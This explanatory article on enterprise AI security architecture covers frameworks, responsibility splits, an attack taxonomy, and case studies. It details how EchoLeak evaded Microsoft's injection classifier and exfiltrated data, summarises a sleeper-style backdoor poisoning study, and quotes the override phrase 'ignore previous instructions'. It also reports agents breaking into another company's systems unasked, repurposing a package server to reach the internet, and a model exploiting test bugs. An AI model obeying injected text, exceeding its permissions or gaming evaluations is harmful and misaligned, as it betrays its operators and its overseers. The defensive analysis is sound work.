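# AI security architecture in the enterprise: the skills, the NIST and ISO frameworks, and the methods of risk assessment

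## What does an AI security architect protect?

An AI security architect decides how an organisation can use AI systems without exposing its data, money and operations to losses it has not agreed to bear. An AI system consists of a model and the data, prompts, software, tools and infrastructure through which people use it. The model is the part that has learned from examples, such as the language model that writes a chatbot's replies. Much of the architect's work concerns the parts around the model: which records a chatbot can read, what it can do without a person's approval, where it runs and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

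An AI security architect does the job of a cybersecurity architect and also needs competence in AI security. *Cybersecurity Architecture*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out the cybersecurity architect's duties as defined in the NICE Framework, the US government's catalogue of cybersecurity work. The architect makes sure that an organisation's technology properly addresses its security requirements. The tasks include turning a proposed capability into technical requirements, reviewing designs, finding gaps and writing a risk management plan. AI appears in none of the tasks, but a later version of the catalogue adds AI security as an area of competence. CISA describes this as the ability to secure AI against cyberattacks, contain it where people use it, and reduce the threat when the AI or its users have malicious intent.

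### Neighbouring jobs

Suppose a retailer wants a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their orders and issues refunds. A machine-learning engineer chooses or adapts the model and works to improve its answers. A security engineer builds and runs the controls, which are technical or organisational measures that make a harmful event less likely or less damaging, such as login checks and alerts. The architect decides what those controls have to achieve and where they go. For example, the architect decides whether the chatbot should be able to issue refunds, up to what amount, and whether staff must approve them first.

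An AI governance lead sets the rules for all of the retailer's AI systems. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, describes this role as setting acceptable levels of risk, checking that controls work, and keeping a register of risks with owners and deadlines. The chief information security officer (CISO) runs the whole security programme, including AI security. In CoSAI's sample escalation table, the CISO or another executive has the authority to shut down an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of actions through tools) in an emergency. The architect gives these people a design and an account of the residual risk, the risk that remains once the controls are in place. Someone with authority over the service then accepts or refuses that risk.

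The *European Cybersecurity Skills Framework (ECSF)* (2022), a set of job profiles from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, also separates the architect's role from those of the CISO, the implementer, the risk manager and the compliance officer. A small organisation may give several of these jobs to one person. In larger ones, problems tend to arise in coordination between the people who hold them. The *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), records practitioners' comments in its consultations that security and AI specialists share little training and use different terms, and that organisations are pushing to adopt AI faster while nobody is clearly responsible for the risk. These are participants' impressions, not survey results, but they suggest why an organisation might want one person who can work with both groups.

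### When the decisions fall

Some decisions have to come before the organisation signs a contract, because a buyer has less to bargain with afterwards. CISA's list of tasks for the architect includes advising on the security requirements in statements of work, the documents that set out what a supplier must deliver. For an AI purchase, this largely means asking for evidence. CoSAI's suggested minimum from a model provider includes a model card (a description of the model, its test results and its intended use), documentation of the training data, and the results of red-team exercises, in which people attack the system with permission. From a cloud platform, CoSAI suggests an independent audit report, a summary of penetration tests and commitments on incident handling.

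While the system is being built, the architect draws its trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parts that the organisation trusts to different degrees. In the retailer's chatbot, one boundary lies between the customer's message and the refund tool. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies, follows NIST in dividing a system's life into six stages: planning and design, data collection, model building, verification, deployment, and operation. It places threat modelling, which means working out who could attack the system and how, in the first stage.

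The architect keeps making decisions after launch. The same guidance calls for fresh verification each time new data or user feedback enters the model. If the retailer later connects the chatbot to its loyalty-card database, the architect has to review the design again, because the earlier approval covered a system that could expose less data.

### The parts of an AI system

Training data is the text, images or records from which the model learned. Training turns this data into weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the model responds to an input. The system prompt is the standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation. Retrieved documents are texts that the software looks up and adds to the prompt when a question comes in, so that the retailer's chatbot can answer from today's order records. Tools are functions the model can call, such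 as the one that pays refunds. Memory is what the system keeps from one session to the next, and logs are records of what happened. Hosting is the hardware and software that all of this runs on.

Security specialists judge damage to each part by three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can read something. Integrity means that nobody has altered it without authority, and availability means that it works when people need it. For the retailer's chatbot, the losses look like this:

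| Part | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Personal or proprietary records leak | The model learns what an attacker wants it to learn | The team cannot retrain the model or trace a fault |
| Model weights | An outsider copies the model and looks for weaknesses at leisure | Answers change although the surrounding software looks the same | The chatbot stops or falls back on another model |
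| System prompt | Outsiders learn business rules, and any password a developer left there | The chatbot follows new standing orders in every conversation | The chatbot runs without its instructions |
| Retrieved documents | One customer sees another's orders | Customers get false answers, or the model follows planted instructions | The model guesses |
| Tools | Access keys to internal systems leak | Refunds go to the wrong account | Staff process refunds by hand |
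| Memory | Old conversations appear in a stranger's session | A planted falsehood affects later sessions | The chatbot loses track of open cases |
| Logs | Everything customers typed leaks at once | An intruder erases the traces | Nobody can reconstruct an incident |
| Hosting | An intruder reads data during processing | An intruder controls everything above it | The whole service stops |

Training data deserves more attention than a database would get in an ordinary application. The NSA guidance points out that a model learns its decision logic from data, so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic too. By contrast, altering a customer's address in a database does not change the program that reads it.

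The guidance also advises organisations to classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input, so a log of answers about medical records needs the same protection as the records. The architect faces a conflict here because investigators want full logs, while CoSAI wants developers to limit an agent's memory and retrieval to the minimum the task needs. A workable design might keep detailed logs for a limited period in a store that the chatbot cannot read.

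### Instructions and data in one stream

Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares language models to the old telephone network. The network carried voices and switching commands on the same line, so a caller who whistled the right tone could control the switch. In the 1980s a new signalling system moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases had a similar flaw. In an attack known as SQL injection, attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Developers can now send the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

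A language model receives the system prompt, the customer's question and the retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), with no separate channel for instructions, and predicts which token comes next. Prompt injection is text that reaches a model as input and makes it follow an attacker's instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the file telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV, and the model may do so.

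Developers can label which text is data and train models to give priority to the real instructions. David C expects such measures to make an attack less likely without ruling it out, because the underlying technology does not distinguish between data and instructions. He thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. He bases this judgement on how the models work but has not proved it, and research continues. His advice is sound either way. The architect should assume that someone can confuse the model and use ordinary software to limit what a confused model can do. For example, a refund cap in the payment system applies regardless of what text the chatbot has read. He adds that if the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

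Outputs also vary from run to run. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), describes AI behaviour as harder to predict than that of other computer systems, and its weaknesses as harder to verify and diagnose.

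This limits what a test can show. Suppose an attack works in 1% of attempts, and attempts are independent. A tester who tries it 20 times has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing it fail every time, while an attacker who tries it 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Security, safety and compliance

Security fails when someone attacks a system and gets what they want. Safety fails when the system causes harm, with or without an attacker, and compliance fails when the organisation does not meet a rule that applies to it. A single incident often involves all three failures, but one can happen without the others.

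CoSAI cites a customer who manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. This was a security failure, whether or not the dealership sold the car, because the customer made the system act against its owner's wishes. On those facts, nobody was harmed and the dealership broke no rule.

Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer an answer that contradicted the airline's policy on bereavement fares. The airline refused to honour it, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay the customer $812.02. Checking the chatbot's answers against the published policy might have helped, but a filter against malicious input would not have, because there was no attack.

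To illustrate a compliance failure, suppose a regulation requires the retailer to keep records of refund decisions for several years, but the retailer deletes its chatbot's session logs after 30 days. The retailer has broken the rule even though every refund was correct and no intruder accessed the system. This mistake is easy to make. CoSAI warns that an agent's session data, including its intermediate reasoning and tool-call history, may count as a record under data regulations.

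### Frameworks, standards, catalogues and laws

People in the field use "framework" loosely for several kinds of document, and the differences affect what an organisation can claim after following one.

- A framework describes outcomes and leaves the method open. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework is voluntary guidance of this sort. The draft by Megas and colleagues is a profile of it, meaning a list of its outcomes adapted to one technology, sector or use.
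- A certifiable standard sets requirements that an outside auditor can check. ISO/IEC 42001 is one, and it covers an organisation's management system for AI: the policies, roles, processes and reviews by which it directs the activity.
- A control catalogue lists specific measures to choose from. NIST SP 800-53 is the main American example. A control overlay selects and adapts its entries for one kind of system, and NIST has been developing overlays for AI.
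- A law binds the organisations it covers whether they like it or not. The EU AI Act imposes obligations according to a system's tier of risk.

Some documents are hard to classify under this scheme. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard, which ETSI summarises as 13 principles across five stages of the life cycle. A voluntary document can also become binding on a supplier once a customer writes it into a contract.

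### Who answers for what

An organisation can obtain an AI system in three main ways. It can buy a finished application, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, as a service. It can build its own application on a vendor's platform, which supplies the models and computing power. Or it can host a model itself, on its own or rented machines. The organisation's share of the responsibility grows from the first option to the third.

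CoSAI breaks the division down by the kind of text that reaches the model. In this table, "vendor" means the developer of the finished application, and "customer" means the organisation that uses or builds the system.

| Text reaching the model | Finished service | Built on a platform | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users type | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| System prompt | Vendor | Customer | Customer |
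| Retrieved documents | Vendor | Shared | Customer |
| Instructions for planning and tool calls | Vendor | Agent platform provider | Customer |
| The model's built-in safety instructions | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

Two of these entries could mislead a buyer. The table makes the vendor of a finished service responsible for retrieved documents, but CoSAI elsewhere leaves data governance and classification to the customer. If the retailer has left its salary files open to all staff and an assistant quotes them to an employee, the retrieval worked as designed and the retailer's permissions were at fault. The last row is doubtful for self-hosting, because an organisation that downloads an open model may have no contract with its maker, and CoSAI's description of self-hosting makes the customer responsible for model safety.

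CoSAI illustrates this division of responsibility with an example in which an attacker uses prompt injection to get past a customer-service chatbot's defences and extract personal data from a connected database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for keeping customers' processes isolated from one another. The application developer should have added the input checks and access controls that keep the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach, and having an incident plan.

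CoSAI states that each component should have exactly one accountable party, although its own tables contain "shared" entries. This principle gets harder to apply as systems act more independently. When a person starts every action, CoSAI holds the user's organisation accountable. When people only approve plans or supervise, the application developer is accountable for the agent's behaviour. When agents work largely alone, the developer shares that accountability with the provider of the agent platform, while the organisation remains accountable for the limits within which the agent operates.

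One firm can also hold several of the roles in the ETSI standard, which distinguishes developers, system operators and data custodians. AI News, a trade publication, gives the example of a financial firm that fine-tunes an open-source model to detect fraud. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on one's own data, makes the firm a developer as well as an operator.

Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished services, move to a platform only when those fall short, and build custom models only if they have deep expertise. Microsoft sells the finished services, so it has an interest in recommending them, but its reasoning that fewer duties require less expertise is fair. Customers who use finished services have less visibility into how the model behaves and depend more on the vendor's safety systems. Microsoft lists usage policies, oversight, and the management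 of identities and access as duties that stay with the customer in every case.

CoSAI leaves the consequences of neglecting an assigned duty to regulation, contracts and internal policy. It advises organisations to write remedies into their agreements with each supplier.

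## How are AI systems attacked?

Someone can attack an AI system long before it goes into service, by planting text that a developer later collects as training data, or while it is in use, by typing into a chat window as a customer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025, NIST AI 100-2e2025) gives security and machine-learning specialists a common vocabulary for such attacks. It classifies them by the stage of the life cycle at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The report covers only attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. An architect also has to consider ordinary intrusions into the servers and accounts around the model, which the report leaves to existing cybersecurity taxonomies.

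### Goals, access and knowledge

The report separates predictive AI, which sorts or scores inputs (as a fraud detector does), from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. With both, an attacker may try to break any of the three security properties: confidentiality (which machine-learning researchers usually call privacy), integrity or availability. To attack availability, for example, an attacker might send inputs that make the model use as much computing time as possible. With generative AI, an attacker may also aim for misuse, which means getting a model to help with a task that its developer has tried to block.

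Attackers with the least access can only send queries and read the answers, as every customer of the retailer's chatbot can. Other attackers can alter the inputs a model will classify, add examples to its training data, or change its source code or weights.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know everything about the model, including its design and training data. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing about it and use the same interface as ordinary users. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Black-box attacks are the most realistic, but defenders test against white-box ones to see how a system holds up in the worst case. Many published defences have failed such tests. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which researchers got past 13 of them with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Unlike much of modern cryptography,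 the common machine-learning methods have no mathematical proof of security, so developers adopt most defences because they appear to work.

| Attack | When it happens | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | During use | Control over an input | A wrong classification |
| Data poisoning | During training | Ability to add or change training examples | A model that fails generally, or on a chosen trigger |
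| Model poisoning | During training or supply | Control over the weights | The same, without touching the data |
| Model extraction | During use | Queries | Information about the model, sometimes a rough copy |
| Training-data extraction | During use | Queries | Text or records from the training data |
| Membership inference | During use | Queries | Knowledge that a certain record was in the training data |
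| Direct prompt injection | During use | A chat window or similar interface | A model that disregards its developer's rules |
| Indirect prompt injection | During use | A place to leave text that the system will read | A model that acts for an outsider with a user's permissions |
| Supply-chain attack | Before installation | A supplier's account or release process | Malicious code or a tampered model inside the organisation |

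### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that the model misclassifies it. The change is often too small for a person to notice. An attacker who knows the model's weights can calculate which small changes will shift its answer most. Without the weights, an attacker can probe the model with queries, typically fewer than 1,000 with recent techniques. The attacker can also train a substitute model and attack that, because an input that fools one model often fools others. Researchers have misled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers, and a face-recognition system with printed eyeglass frames.

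Real attackers seem to use cruder methods than mathematical optimisation. In one study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites that collect passwords), researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used optimisation. ID.me, an identity-verification service for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020. The fraudsters wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of other people to claim unemployment benefits. Some fraudsters did get through. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs to get false driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

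If the retailer used a model to assess photographs of damaged goods, it should therefore prepare for cropped and blurred pictures before those optimised to fool the model.

### Poisoning

Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the weights directly. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which its developer will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to find, because the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose, such as an unusual phrase. Researchers demonstrated poisoning before today's language models existed, in 2006 against software that generated signatures for computer worms and in 2008 against spam filters.

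Earlier studies of language models assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that is an impractical amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase.

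The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured its effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training with 250 or 500 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the additional clean text did not protect the larger models.

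The team chose gibberish, a mild form of harm, partly because they could measure it without training the models further. They also tested a more dangerous behaviour at a later stage, fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. This test is closer to what an enterprise does. If the retailer fine-tunes its chatbot on customers' conversations, it cannot rely on many honest conversations to offset a few hundred malicious ones.

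Neither experiment shows that 250 web pages can give a commercial model a dangerous backdoor. When Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch, they tested only a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish. In a smaller experiment, they continued training an existing model and made it switch from English to German. They leave open whether a more complex behaviour, such as an agent misusing its tools in certain situations, would require more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor survives the safety training that developers normally do afterwards, although further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They placed the documents in the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's selection and filtering. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for much larger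 ones.

### Extraction and membership inference

An attacker who can only send queries to a model may still learn what was in its training data. In training-data extraction, the attacker gets a generative model to reproduce material it memorised, which might include personal records or source code. Membership inference reveals only whether a particular record was in the training data. It can work because models often respond more confidently to examples they were trained on than to similar ones they were not. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, showing that a person's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis.

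Vassilev and colleagues cite published privacy attacks on models that use healthcare data. They also point out the limits of cryptographic methods that keep data secret during training. Even with these methods, a finished model's answers may reveal information about its training data.

In model extraction, an attacker collects enough of a model's answers to train a substitute that behaves similarly, and can then experiment on the substitute without anyone noticing. Researchers demonstrated this against Proofpoint, an email security company, by training a copy of its filter and using what they learned to get past the real one. No known attack in the wild followed from the demonstration. It does suggest that the harm from a copied model can go beyond lost intellectual property, because a copy of a security filter helps people evade the original.

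### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Direct prompt injection comes from the person using the system. The customer who talked a car dealership's chatbot into a $1 sale used only the chat window. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) mentions a well-known example in which users got past ChatGPT's content rules by asking it to play a character called DAN. The paper also cites a distinction between goal hijacking, in which the attacker makes the model do a different task, and prompt leaking, in which the attacker makes it reveal its hidden instructions.

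An attacker can carry out indirect prompt injection without access to the system, by leaving instructions in a web page, email or document that the system later reads. In one early case, text hidden in a web page made Microsoft's Bing Chat override its rules and try to trick its user into handing over information. Indirect attacks are often more serious for an enterprise, because an outsider who manipulates an employee's assistant may be able to do whatever the employee can, while a customer who manipulates a retailer's chatbot can do only what the chatbot can do for customers.

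### Why the repair for SQL injection does not carry over

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by separating commands from data, but language models lack this separation. David C therefore calls it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, because the comparison leads experienced web developers to expect a complete fix.

David C prefers to compare a language model with a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he describes language models as "inherently confusable". An architect should therefore ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. Blocking known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", does little to prevent these attacks, because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways.

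Not all defenders are so pessimistic. Some use labelling and training to make attacks rarer, and others think the problem is defined too broadly. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) compares prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of its allotted memory. Once specialists had identified one type, the stack overflow, they could build a safeguard that blocks it in most cases. Ravia wants equally specific safeguards for particular kinds of prompt injection. His employer sells this sort of protection, and he has not yet shown that attackers cannot switch to another kind.

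David C recommends limiting the model's actions with ordinary software. He warns that SQL injection led to a decade of data leaks before safer defaults became common, and that companies are now building generative AI into their products in the same unprepared way.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files, internal sites and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot may retrieve that email. In 2025, an outsider's text could reach the same prompt as the company's internal documents this way. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, showed that the model would follow instructions in such an email and apply them to those documents, which breached the trust boundary between outside messages and internal data.

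The attack had to get past several safeguards. Microsoft ran a classifier to catch prompt injection in incoming text. The researchers avoided it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. They also wrote the email to seem relevant to many subjects, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it. When the employee later asked a question, the model put sensitive details into the web address of an image on the attacker's server. Microsoft's filter for removing outside links from answers missed one way of writing them. The employee's browser was supposed to load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Teams service that fetched outside addresses on request. The details left the company as soon as the browser tried to show the image.

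The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open a link or approve anything. The employee did have to ask Copilot a question after the email arrived, but Copilot users do this routinely. They would have noticed little wrong, since the email also contained an instruction to the recipient not to refer to it, and Copilot left it out of its sources.

Everything in Copilot's context could have leaked: the chat history, the emails and files it had retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. Copilot can read only what the employee can read, so the potential loss depended on which employee's Copilot the attacker reached. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high).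 An organisation that sets repair deadlines by severity score could have set a different deadline depending on which score it used.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft completed a fix on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft began to strip the relevant kinds of links and images from outside content, and reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain contexts. According to Ravia, no setting available to customers could have prevented the attack. Customers of this finished service depended on the vendor for protection, although those who had restricted access to their files had less data at risk.

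Reddy and Gujral think a hard separation between outside and inside content could have blocked EchoLeak. One of their suggestions is to put tags around outside text and instruct the model not to obey anything between them. This is weaker than a hard separation because it works only if the model follows that instruction. Keeping outside email out of the prompt would restore a real boundary, but Copilot would then miss some messages the employee needs.

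The same pattern occurs in other products. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows these flaws, counts about a dozen earlier examples and attributes them to a combination he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Copilot, which researchers found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That attack also began with an email, but the user had to click a link. In 2025, a related flaw called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when users connected it to Gmail. The service's own computers sent the data out, so a company that monitored only its employees' browsers and laptops might not have detected the attack.

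David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, Copilot could not have used internal files while reading a stranger's email.

### Supply-chain attacks

In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with a model, a software package or a tool connector before an organisation installs it. A downloaded model may contain malicious code or a backdoor. Ordinary acceptance tests can miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to include the input that triggers it.

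In March 2026, attackers placed two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python software. LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets an application call models from many providers, and it is an attractive target because it handles the access keys for those providers. The attackers had obtained a key for publishing LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner they had already compromised. The malware collected passwords and keys from each infected computer and sent them to the attackers. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* links the case to a series of attacks by a group called TeamPCP, which had hit Trivy on 19 March and the security company Checkmarx on 23 March. Such attacks spread because keys stolen from one project can give attackers access to the next.

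PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes between the upload and the quarantine. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's account is probably more reliable, because PyPI runs the index and breaks its figure down into stages. Organisations checking whether they were affected should search the longer period in either case.

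The downloads came to about 780 a minute, compared with LiteLLM's usual 1,700 or so installations a minute. From this, PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations were set to fetch the newest version. The rest were fixed to an older, clean version. The number of victims is unknown and may be far below the number of downloads, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

On 30 March, LiteLLM released a clean version from a new release process with isolated environments and stricter checks. It also adopted a publishing method recommended by PyPI, which replaces long-lived keys and helps users spot releases that did not come from a project's usual process. However, LiteLLM (2026) reports that on 21 October the company's own process built, signed and published another malicious version, which stole credentials and loaded tools for running commands remotely. Its digital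 signature was genuine and identified LiteLLM as the source, so customers who checked only the package's origin would have accepted it.

Attackers also target packages from model providers. In May 2026 they published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including one for calling models from the French company Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly rather than through the package.

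Tool connectors, which link a model to other software, are another route of attack. Many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from Anthropic. In April 2026 the firm OX Security reported a weakness in Anthropic's software kit for MCP, which ran any command it received when starting a connector on the same machine. In LiteLLM's product, an attacker needed a valid access key to reach the affected function, and the company has since restricted it to administrators. OX Security did not report an attack, but the weakness affects how an architect assigns permissions, because permission to add a connector that starts this way can amount to permission to run any program on the server.

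## What can AI agents now do, and what has gone wrong?

AI agents can now complete tasks that would take an expert many hours, write and run programs, and find flaws in software that its makers missed. An attacker who hijacks an agent can do whatever the agent can do, and attackers can also use these abilities through their own AI. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing used the same abilities to break into another company's systems, although nobody had asked them to.

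### Capabilities that change a design

When an agent can handle only a few minutes of work, a person can check each result before the next step. An agent that works for hours may take hundreds of actions between checks, so the architect needs software to enforce limits in the meantime.

An agent's tools determine what it can affect. A retailer's chatbot can pay out wrong refunds, while a coding agent with a command line can run any program that its account allows. Agents also use tools in ways that nobody planned. OpenAI gave its agents access to an internal server for installing software packages, and they used it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

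AI agents' ability to find and exploit software flaws weakens any boundary that depends on a single piece of software. It also leaves organisations less time to fix them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Coordination between agents complicates risk assessment, because assessors usually examine one system at a time. OpenAI warns that agents can share discoveries and combine weaknesses, passwords and permissions into attack routes that separate assessments would miss.

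### How long a task can an agent complete?

Researchers measure a task's length by the time a human expert would need for it. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, has an estimated 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks. The estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and employs Cotra. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR has few tasks that long.

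The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the tasks would take a human expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase per year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or a little less than threefold per year. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. They succeeded on the longest tasks almost every time, so the test could no longer measure their limits. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

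Models can also cheat in tests. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden methods more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added in November that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

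The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such measurements exaggerate what agents can do at work. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where real tasks are messier than test tasks and agents can complete only much shorter ones. OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success (the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time) also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's figures implied.

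This is a good reason to doubt that an agent can replace an employee, since an employer needs it to succeed most of the time. It is less reassuring about attacks, because an attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success.

### Simulated attacks on whole networks

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. One, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours in total.

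| Range | Published | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
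| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Each version of Mythos Preview made only ten attempts, so chance could explain the rise from three successes to six. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier version could not, so some improvement is likely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* stresses that the first tests were easier than a real attack. The model already had access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences.

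Zero Energy was harder, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to success, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and that a model solved it on the range's first use. The models had to take administrative control of the fictional company's research systems. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while one by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

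The network still had no security team, and AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' password protections. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's admission that a configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, although they had no login details. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do after an intruder gets inside a network than of how it would get in.

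The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, says the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He also says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

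Haigh expects models that anyone can download to reach similar abilities during 2027, because they have trailed the leading models by four to six months. He advises organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier.

### Three sources of harm

An attacker who uses AI can harm an organisation that has no AI system of its own. The attacker's model runs elsewhere, so the victim cannot filter its prompts or restrict its tools. The useful controls are ordinary security measures, but the organisation has to apply them faster: exposing fewer systems to the internet, patching promptly, using phishing-resistant logins, and deciding in advance who can disconnect a system.

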